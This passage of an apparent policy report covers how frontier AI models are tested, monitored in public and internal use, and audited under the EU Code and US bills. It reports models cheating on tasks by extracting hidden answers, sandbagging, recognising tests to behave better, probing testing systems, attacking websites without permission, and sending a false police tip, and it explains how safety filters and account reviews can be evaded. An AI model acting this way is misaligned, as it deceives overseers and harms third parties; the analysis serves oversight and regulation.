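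Next, the testers choose which version of the model to test. To measure ability, they need the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. To measure safeguards, they need the version customers get. For METR's (2026) outside evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's raw written reasoning. A later team cannot repeat a test if the report names the model but not the version or its safeguards.

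### Eliciting full ability

Testers decide how hard to push the model by choosing the prompts, the tools and any further training, and by setting a token budget for each attempt. The budget can affect results considerably on long tasks. The AI Security Institute gave models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and plotted their progress against the tokens they used. It used a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its estimates of how fast hacking ability grows.

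If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it reflects the budget as much as the model. Counting software crashes and refusals as failures is another sign of poor testing.

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the Institute thinks its 2026 tests may slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it did not tune the tests for them. Only a second round with tuned tests could confirm that the underestimate is slight.

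Sandbagging is harder to deal with because extra effort may not overcome it. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published the results of a contest between teams that compared ten methods of detecting it. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of that month's research, describes an experiment in which two kinds of further training failed to bring out models' hidden abilities. The researchers had hidden those abilities behind a password, and a model that learned to sandbag by itself might be easier or harder to catch.

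A model has to recognise a test before it can behave differently in one. The Code's definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but the Institute finds that newer models are harder to oversee through that reasoning. Obviously artificial names, files or tasks make a test easier to recognise, and testers can reduce the problem by building tasks from records of real use.

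### Testing safeguards

The more the safety argument relies on safeguards, the harder testers should attack them. If a developer argues that its model cannot help with biological weapons at all, the filters matter little. If the model could help and only the filters prevent it, the filters need the most demanding test of the round. Assessments under the Code cover whether safeguards work as planned, whether people have got around them, and how likely they are to become less effective.

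Time to a successful attack is a better measure than pass or fail. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, describes how long the Institute's testers took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. But the testers could still bypass every system's safeguards in some way. The attackers in the Code's scenario have months, so several hours of expert work would hardly slow them down.

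A developer has tested its safeguards poorly if its testers tried only published jailbreaks, or if they gave up after a fixed time and reported the model as "robust". Its test report should state how many hours the testers spent attacking the safeguards and how skilled they were.

### Testing behaviour

Behaviour tests measure what a model does when it could break its instructions. Testers choose the situations, the temptations in them and the line between a clever solution and a violation. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An ability test would miss this because it measures only whether a model can carry out such an attack.

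Misbehaviour can also distort the ability tests. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested using the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

The way testers count cheating can change a model's score considerably. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly and another 20 by cheating. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 75% if the testers drop those 20 tasks. A developer that changed the rule between two rounds of testing could report a rise or fall of 20 points even if the model had not changed.

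Automated monitors catch only some cheating. The AI Security Institute describes its count of cheating attempts as a lower bound because its monitor may miss cases. In one hacking test, which staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the Institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Testers who scored only final answers would have recorded a simple failure, so a report deserves little trust if it gives no sign that anyone read the transcripts.

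### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers run *n* trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Three hundred clean trials support a claim of "below 1%", but a claim of "below 1 in 10,000" needs about 30,000. Running that many is feasible for short questions that a computer can score, but not for long tasks. An attempt of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder, so 30,000 attempts would cost roughly $2.5 million.

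A developer that repeats a test until no failures appear can't report the result as if it came from a single test. If the true failure rate is 1%, a set of 300 trials has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, and ten such sets have about a 40% chance of including at least one with none. Reporting only that set would mislead readers, so the developer has to fix the number of trials or the stopping rule in advance and report every set.

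The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred prompts that testers wrote as 30 variations on each of ten ideas carry much less information than 300 separate ideas. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here *m* is the number of variations per idea and *r* is the correlation between their results. With m = 30 and r = 0.5, the 300 prompts provide about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 15%. Missed failures also raise the bound. If the scoring system catches 80% of failures, the bound becomes 3/(0.8n).

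Ability tests usually have far fewer trials. Ten failed attacks out of ten support only the claim that the model succeeds less than 26% of the time. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing all ten. An attacker who tries 50 times with the same model has a 92% chance of at least one success. Those attempts would cost about $4,250 at the price for Opus 4.5, or about $60 at The Decoder's figure of $1.19 per attempt for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

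All of these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use, which is often false. Users make requests that no tester thought of and connect models to tools that the test did not include. Attackers also choose prompts deliberately, changing a prompt until it works and then sharing it. A model could refuse 30,000 harmful requests in a row and still comply nearly every time with someone who knows a universal jailbreak. The bound would then be correct for the prompts in the test but almost useless for predicting how often that attacker succeeds.

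A model that fails on 1 in 10,000 relevant requests will fail 1,000 times a day if it handles ten million of them daily. A clean test result is therefore best read as an upper limit on the rate of ordinary failures under test conditions, which the developer then has to check against what happens in use.

### How fast results expire

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a test range with a 32-step attack. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Later in the year, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole attack. By then the range could hardly measure further improvement, because the strongest models were already scoring close to the maximum.

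The Institute had already begun to build harder ranges. The hardest is Zero Energy, the subject of the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It simulates a company network with stronger security, and its designers deliberately planted no way in. As Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports, the Institute spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The results came out on 1 December:

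| Model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models designed and ran their own experiments and built or repaired tools. The Institute had not seen this behavior in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

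The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The Institute also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. That is right for a test of ability, but it means the result does not describe the public version.

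The setup error is the most awkward of these because nobody planned it. Most testing faults make a model look weaker than it is, but this one made it look stronger. Twelve successes in twelve runs support a success rate of at least 78%, as they would in a clean test, but only for an attacker with the same advantage. If all the models had that advantage, the gap between Sol and the Astra models still stands. The Institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at the critical level.

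GPT-5.6 Sol failed where its successors succeeded, which shows how quickly older test results can go out of date. METR published its evaluation of Sol in June, and by August OpenAI could no longer rule out critical ability in Astra. A safety argument that cited Sol's failures would still have been accurate for Sol, but it would no longer have covered OpenAI's newer models.

Estimates of the pace of progress also go out of date. In November 2025 the Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A developer that used the November figure to set its safety margin would have had to recalculate it three months later.

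Building a test now takes longer than running one. The Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November, and twelve runs at the median cost come to about $2,000. But the Institute had needed five months to build a range, and the first Astra models tested on it solved it in every completed run. Regulators who require retesting should therefore also ask who is building the next test, and start that work before models reach the top score on the current one.

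### Comparing with the last round

Imperfect tests can still show change if the method and the baseline stay constant. A test that misses a third of one model's ability will miss about a third of the next model's too, so the increase will still be visible.

For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking skills of AI models, ran the same test suites on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra. It rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. On a second suite, which tests whole attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

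The newer model is clearly much better at hacking, even if all of those numbers are too low. But both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the test is flawed: its difficulty labels evidently don't match what is difficult for a model. We therefore can't infer from the scores how close a model is to solving an elite challenge.

Keeping a test constant helps only while models can still score higher or lower on it. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones and never solved Zero Energy, so the first range was almost too easy for it and the second too hard. Neither range alone can show how far the Astra models moved beyond GPT-5.6 Sol. A set of tasks of graded difficulty is more useful, and testers should run the old and new tests side by side for a while before retiring the old one.

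Comparing results over time also requires the error to stay constant, but models' ability to recognise tests may change. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10% of real cases but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is 8%. If its successor breaks instructions just as often in real use but recognises 60% of tests, the measured rate falls to 4%. The developer would report that violations had halved, although only the model's ability to recognise tests had improved. Comparisons over time are therefore safer for ability, where a rise is hard to fake, than for good behaviour.

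Small samples make the results noisy. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. If the two versions were equally good, a gain that large would still occur by chance almost one time in five. The later version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, an industrial control range, which is better evidence of progress than the doubled score.

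Keeping the method constant conflicts with the duty to use the best elicitation available. A developer can do both by testing the new model twice, once with last round's method and once with the best current one. If the old model scored 20% last round, and the new model scores 30% with the old method and 50% with the new one, the model accounts for 10 points of the rise and better testing for the other 20. A developer that changes both at once and reports only one score per round cannot separate their effects.

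### Writing the decision

The round ends when the developer compares the results with limits it set beforehand. Under the Code, a signatory divides most risks into measurable tiers based on the model's abilities, and at least one tier must be above the model's current level.

The Model Report must explain why and how the company decided to go ahead, including any part that outside evaluators played. It must explain how the testers elicited the model's abilities and scored the results. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, which shows how much depends on the safeguards. For each relevant evaluation, the company attaches at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can reveal a broken test, such as one in which the model refused every question, but they are too few to estimate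 a failure rate.

The decision also has to account for inconclusive results. OpenAI's August statement on Astra is a reasonable example to follow, since the company admitted its uncertainty and expanded the testing of its safeguards while its evaluations continued. If a model instead counts as safe until a test proves it dangerous, developers benefit from weak tests. An inspector should be suspicious if the limit changed after the results came in, or if the written decision would be the same whatever the scores.

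## Monitoring models in public use and inside the company

Testing can find only the failures that occur under test conditions, so developers also have to monitor models in use. Regulators call this post-market monitoring once a model is on the market. Developers use much the same methods to monitor their own staff's use of models, including models unavailable outside the company.

### What developers watch

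Usage and integration data show how many people use a model, through which products and with which tools. A developer might notice that one customer's requests have tripled in a week, or that many customers have started connecting the model to software that can make payments. The developer can see these changes in account records and traffic counts without reading any conversations.

Application-level data cover what people ask for in a particular product, how the model answers, and what it does when it carries out a multi-step task as an agent. Most misuse appears in these data, but the model's developer often sees only part of them. For example, if another company has built an email tool on the model, the developer may see only a request for a polite letter about an unpaid bill, while that company can also see that the letter went to 5,000 strangers.

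A developer that monitors only its own servers will miss most of the evidence of impacts and incidents, because these happen outside the software. Victims, police and security firms usually learn of a fraud or a break-in before the developer does, and they can rarely tell which model the attacker used.

### From the log to the risk assessment

Monitoring starts with logs. A useful log records the time, the account, the exact model version, the text and every action the model took with a tool. Without the version, nobody can connect a failure in use to that model's test results. The developer has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong. Samwald and colleagues note in the EU Code that information about a serious incident is often scattered, and that systems may have overwritten it by the time the developer hears of the incident.

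Next, software flags suspicious cases, usually with a classifier, which is a model trained to sort conversations into harmful and harmless. The classifier can run live and block an action, or it can review the logs afterwards, which leaves time for more careful analysis but is too late to stop the action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a live classifier that the company built for its own tests in August. When a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

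People then review what the software flags and decide whether each case is real and what to do about it, for example closing an account or calling the police.

The last step is to feed the findings into the risk assessment, which developers can easily skip because each case already looks closed. For example, reviewers might close 40 accounts in a month for using the same jailbreak. This deals with those users, but if the developer's safety argument relies on the claim that experts need several hours to find a jailbreak, it is now out of date because ordinary users are sharing one. Under the EU Code, monitoring results like these can require the developer to widen its assessment or repeat it in full.

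### Ten dangerous conversations in ten million

Dangerous use is hard to detect, even with a good filter, because it is rare. Suppose a model handles 10 million conversations a day and 10 of them are dangerous. A filter catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second review keeps 90% of the correctly flagged conversations and 1% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
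|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the filter | 9 | about 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| After the second review | about 8 | about 100 | 1 in 13 |

The general formula for the share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous is

share = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here *p* is the fraction of conversations that are dangerous, *s* is the fraction of those that the filter catches, and *f* is the fraction of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. When *p* is one in a million, most flags are false alarms. For half the flags to be real, the filter would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless conversation in a million.

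The second stage determines how many human reviewers the developer needs. If each case takes 15 minutes and a reviewer spends six hours a day on cases, the developer would need more than 400 reviewers on duty every day to read everything the filter flags, but only five to read what is left after the second stage. The second stage therefore has to be largely automatic too.

A developer can make the filter more sensitive, but this produces many more false alarms and requires more reviewers. Suppose a stricter setting catches 99% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. After the second review, the developer finds about 9 true cases a day instead of 8, along with 1,000 false alarms instead of 100, and now needs 42 reviewers.

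The two stages together miss about two dangerous conversations a day, or roughly 700 a year. These misses are unlikely to be random, because someone who has found a way past the filter will get past it nearly every time. They probably include conversations with the most skilled attackers.

Measuring how many cases a filter misses is also hard. In the example, it misses one conversation a day, so an auditor reading unflagged conversations at random would have to read about 10 million to expect to find one. The practical method is to plant known dangerous conversations in the traffic and count how many the filter catches. If it catches 90 of 100, its true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%, provided the planted conversations resemble those of real attackers.

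Reviewing whole accounts instead of single conversations helps detect misuse spread across several conversations. Suppose someone splits a dangerous project into five conversations, each with a 20% chance of being flagged. There is a 67% chance that at least one is flagged, and a reviewer who then opens the whole account can see the project. An attacker can get around this by using a separate account for each conversation.

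In September, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

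People would have needed more than a thousand working years to read those 9.2 million transcripts at 15 minutes each, so the company had little choice but to use a model. But a model reviewing work by its own family may have the same blind spots. If Claude tends to wrongly classify a certain kind of action as harmless, it could both take that action and approve it.

The search was so wide because an earlier one had missed an incident. In July, Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. That search left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. The company came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. A better filter would not have caught it, because the July search did not include those transcripts.

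Human reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic found that staff had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives. Reviewers of customers' conversations can easily do the same when they see a dozen false alarms for every real case. If reviewers in the example wrongly dismissed a quarter of the real cases flagged to them, they would act on six of the original ten each day.

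### Privacy and the life of a log

In the example, staff would read roughly 36,500 harmless conversations a year, some about illness, money or family. In *Beyond Training*, a study of how governments could regulate AI models in use, Ansari (2026) notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring training runs does. The law on monitoring requests is also less developed than the technology.

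Developers can reduce the intrusion by removing names before anyone reads a text, showing reviewers only the flagged passage, or analysing only metadata such as the time, length and number of requests. Each method hides information a reviewer might need. Metadata can show that an account sends thousands of requests every night, but not whether it is translating novels or probing a bank's servers.

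How long a developer keeps its logs matters as much as who reads them. A company that deletes conversations after 30 days protects its users' privacy, but if it discovers a new jailbreak, it can't find out who used it two months earlier. Anthropic could find its January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts.

Those transcripts came from tests, so they contained no private information about customers. A developer can reasonably delete customers' conversations after weeks and keep the logs of its own tests and agents for years. A single required retention period for everything would either put customers' privacy at risk or destroy the evidence from internal use.

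### What the EU requires after release

The EU Code requires signatories to conduct "appropriate" post-market monitoring. They use the results to check whether the risk is still acceptable and whether their Model Reports need updating. They must also use best efforts to gather information for forecasting when their models will reach the next level of danger.

The monitoring has to cover the model's abilities, its tendencies, the tools it can use and its effects. A developer that sells its own products, such as a chatbot, must monitor the model inside them as well. The Code gives eleven examples of methods, which signatories must take into account but need not all use:

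- Hearing from people: user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, bug bounties and regular talks with those affected.
- Looking outward: public leaderboards, support for independent research, and watching software repositories, known malware and online forums for patterns of use.
- Looking at the developer's own data: logging that protects privacy, records of broken usage rules, and features that outsiders cannot see, such as a model's hidden reasoning.

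Hidden reasoning is the method most likely to lose value, since newer models are harder to oversee through what they write down.

The Code sets no minimum for how much traffic to monitor, how many cases a filter may miss or how long to keep logs. A developer with a feedback form, a bounty and a small log sample could argue that its monitoring is appropriate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* suggests no minimums either, because Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring out to keep their review manageable. An inspector will learn most by asking what share of planted cases the monitoring caught and how quickly.

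The Code requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Access can be online, at the developer's offices or on hardware the developer supplies. The developer chooses the evaluators using criteria it must publish. These requirements don't apply if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

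Evaluators also get some protection. The developer may use their results only to assess and reduce risk, and may not train its models on their test questions without permission. It may not sue them or cut off their access for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days except in unusual cases.

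Outside testing is a good way to find problems that the developer's own filter misses, because outsiders have different ideas about what to look for. They can show that an attack works, but they can't tell how many people are already using it because they don't see the logs.

Article 72 of the AI Act places a separate duty, called "post-market monitoring", on providers of high-risk AI systems. These systems are finished products for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or medical diagnosis, whatever the size of the model inside. Providers must write a monitoring plan and collect performance data throughout the system's life, partly from the organisations that use it. They use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight.

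The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the digital omnibus, moved that date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 has little practical effect until the rules apply. The delay does not affect the duties for models with systemic risk.

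A company can have both duties at once. A developer that sells a hiring tool built on its own frontier model already has to check under the Code whether the model has become dangerous, and will have to check under Article 72 whether the tool still ranks applicants accurately. A firm that builds the same tool on someone else's model will have only the Article 72 duty, and the Code does not oblige it to share its logs with the model's developer.

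### Models the developer cannot see

How much a developer can monitor depends on where the model runs. If customers reach it through the developer's servers, the developer can log and filter everything. Some business customers insist on contracts that bar the developer from storing anything. The developer can still filter their conversations live, but nobody can search them later unless the customers keep their own logs. If a customer runs the model on its own machines, the developer can't see how it is used.

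Monitoring is hardest when the weights are public, because anyone can run the model on a private computer and the developer doesn't know who has a copy. But publishing the weights makes testing easier for outside evaluators. It is one of the ways a developer can give them access under the Code, and they can then test the model as thoroughly as they like.

One substitute is to watch for a model's effects. Security firms can look for signs that a model helped write malware, and researchers can follow the forums where people share modified versions of the model. This can detect harm that leaves public traces, such as a wave of similar attacks, but only after the harm has begun, and it would miss someone quietly planning a biological weapon.

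Another proposal is to make cloud companies keep the records. Most people who run a large model rent the computers, so cloud companies could check who their customers are, as banks do. Ansari points out that such checks suit training, where a few large customers run long jobs, better than everyday use, where software sends vast numbers of small requests. The checks also miss models small enough to run on a home computer.

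Ansari rated twenty methods for monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use, and found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. But the methods work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings rely on evidence from four vendors, and a second rater checked only seven of the twenty, so the count of fifteen is less certain than the general pattern.

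The better substitutes for monitoring a model after its weights are released are steps taken before the release. The Code suggests holding back the weights at first and giving access in stages, starting with vetted users and widening access as monitoring results come in. A developer that does this can watch the model for some months while still controlling it. It should also test the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them, and use a larger safety margin, because it can't correct mistakes after the release.

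### What developers monitor inside the company

A developer's staff use its models before anyone else does, often with fewer safeguards and with the models given access to the company's code and computers. These models can also be more capable than the public ones. In August, for example, OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

Anthropic says it reviews the logs of its coding agents after the fact and runs its most autonomous agents in isolated environments or under live classifiers. Software also checks changes to the company's infrastructure code before they take effect. Monitoring was less complete for tests of the models, especially tests that other firms ran. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

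Reviewing a sample of transcripts is a good way to find common problems, but it often misses rare ones. If a company reviews 10% of its transcripts, it has a 10% chance of seeing an event that happened in only one run. If the same thing happened in five separate runs, the chance of seeing at least one of them rises to 41%. A 10% chance is far too low for an event as serious as a model attacking a real company's server, even if it happens only once.

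Since August, Anthropic has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. It has not said how much use remains unmonitored. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

If training penalises a model whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the behaviour, which would make the monitor useless. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid rewarding evasion.

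### Summaries of internal risk in the American texts

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of risk from internal use of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The law, as quoted by Kodama and Chen, lets a developer instead follow "another reasonable schedule" if it gives the office that schedule in writing.

The July FRONTIER Act would create a similar federal duty, also with a default of three months, but a developer could change the schedule only if the Under Secretary agreed. This improves on California's approach, where a developer can choose yearly summaries just by announcing them, and the state would have to argue that a year is unreasonable.

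The U.S. House of Representatives bill also goes further by requiring a large developer's safety framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to release it. Incident reports would have to state whether the incident was associated with internal use, and the licensed verifiers' work would also cover internal use. The summaries would be confidential, but the Under Secretary would have to review every one, and state attorneys general could request them.

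The summary may be the main thing the government sees about a model that never leaves the company. The bill requires a public report only when a developer deploys a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party, so an internal model needs no public report, however powerful it is.

Both texts call for a summary of the developer's own assessment, but neither sets a standard for the underlying monitoring or gives the government the logs. A company that reviews 1% of its transcripts and finds nothing can truthfully send the same summary as one that reviews them all and finds nothing. The summaries would be more useful if companies had to state what share of internal use they monitor and how many planted test cases they catch.

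They also cover only models that meet the law's definition of a frontier model, so a company does not have to report on a leading model trained with less compute than the threshold.

### Does the EU's law reach internal use?

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that a company uses but does not sell. Those who think it doesn't point first to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. Most of the duties also fall on companies that place a model on the market, so a company that only uses its model internally appears to have none.

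The opposing view is that a model that writes a company's software or runs its security checks is being used for daily work, not research, even if no customer can buy it. Ansari cites a legal analysis in which Matteo Pistillo concludes that the Act applies to internally deployed AI systems with only narrow exceptions. But that conclusion is about systems, while the duties at issue here concern models, and Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how to apply those duties to internal use in practice.

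A recital in the Act treats a developer's model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into a product or service, but not when the model serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under that test, the law probably does not cover a model that only helps researchers plan experiments. It probably does cover a model that screens customers' conversations for danger, because the company could not safely offer its service without it. A model that writes most of the code for the company's products, now a common use, is harder to classify.

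The Code's wording favours covering models used inside the company as well as those in public use. Signatories may proceed with the development, sale "and/or the use" of a model only if the risks are acceptable. Their Model Reports must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the report is due before a model goes on the market, and post-market monitoring starts after that, so a model that the company never intends to sell has no deadline for the report and no start date for the monitoring.

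The Code therefore covers internal use fairly well for a model headed for release, since the developer will eventually have to account for it. The EU's position is weak for a model that stays inside the company, and the American texts are clearly better because they explicitly mention internal use. If companies start keeping their strongest models internal, the EU will need to amend the Act or issue guidance that settles how it applies to them.

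### How monitoring lagged at Anthropic

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that an unwanted action can go unnoticed for a long time, even at a company that is looking for such actions. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it should not have done. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

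On 18 July, during an automated test, a small model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved crime. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports. Almost 90% of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip.

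Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not noticed the tip either, because the system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them. That limited the harm but also meant that no outsider could complain. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the test instructions banned logins, purchases and anything destructive, but not form submissions in general. A monitor that only compared the model's actions with that list might have allowed the false tip. It would have needed a broader check, such as whether the action could mislead or burden a real person.

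Anthropic had also scanned 481 million of its transcripts for signs of internet access. On 9 September, 19 days before it found the tip, it reported that the scan had found no further cases as severe as the four break-ins. That statement may well have been accurate, because Anthropic considers the website cases much less severe, but readers could have wrongly concluded that nothing else had gone wrong.

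None of the duties described above would clearly have forced faster discovery. A false tip is far from a catastrophic risk, so it would not belong in a quarterly summary. Deadlines for reporting incidents generally start when the developer learns of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one with good monitoring. Legislators could correct this by requiring developers to report how long each incident went undetected and to detect serious ones within a set time.

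According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". A regulator could apply the same condition more widely, letting a developer give an agent access to real websites only after the developer has planted cases of misbehaviour and shown that its monitoring detects them within hours.

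## Independent verifiers and auditors

Developers do most of this testing and monitoring themselves. An outsider can check their work in two ways. In a compliance audit, the outsider checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework. In an adequacy assessment, the outsider judges whether the framework would keep the risk acceptable even if the developer followed it perfectly.

Suppose a framework commits a developer to a biological-weapons test every six months, and the test consists of 20 multiple-choice questions. A developer that runs it on time passes the compliance audit, but an adequacy assessor should object that the answers provide very little information about the danger. A compliance auditor can work mainly from records and interviews, while an adequacy assessor has to know enough about the subject to have designed a better test.

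The July FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to undergo a compliance audit every year. Very large ones would also need continuous assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

### The yearly compliance audit

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company's first audit would be due a year after enactment or 90 days after it becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor would not need a licence but would need "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

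The auditor has access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may forbid note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they may leave the auditor without evidence if the developer later disputes what a document contained.

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework and describes any material deviations. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power. Depending on what the auditor considers material, a developer that ran 19 of 20 promised tests might have substantially complied, even if the missing test was the one for biological weapons.

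The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The drafting is inconsistent about which version the government receives. One clause gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security the redacted report on request, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

### The IVO cycle

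To get a licence, an applicant submits a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan sets out the applicant's tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe corrective action and check the results, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry.

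An IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment. An accounting firm could hold the licence and hire specialists to test the models, but it would remain responsible for the whole assessment, and the specialists would have the same obligations as the firm.

The IVO has stronger access rights than the compliance auditor. The developer must give its IVO unredacted material and access to staff and systems on request. The developer can impose security rules only if they are reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report.

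The IVO decides how often to report, but it must do so at least every six months. Each report starts a cycle with these deadlines:

1. On day 0, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. By day 14, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections.
3. By day 21, the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
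4. By day 30, the developer sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report containing its framework, the key findings and the IVO's opinion. By the same date, it publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

Sending the report to both at once is a good rule because it keeps the developer from holding back bad findings or bargaining over the final wording. But the bill doesn't stop an IVO from showing the developer earlier drafts, so the regulations should require the IVO to keep those drafts and the developer's comments.

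A larger weakness of the cycle is that the bill requires the developer to respond to the recommendations but does not expressly require it to carry them out. A developer could apparently promise very little, receive an unfavourable opinion, forward it on time and still meet every deadline. The Under Secretary could close this gap through the licensing regulations, which must cover the circumstances "mandating corrective action". The bill also provides for out-of-cycle reports and emergency orders.

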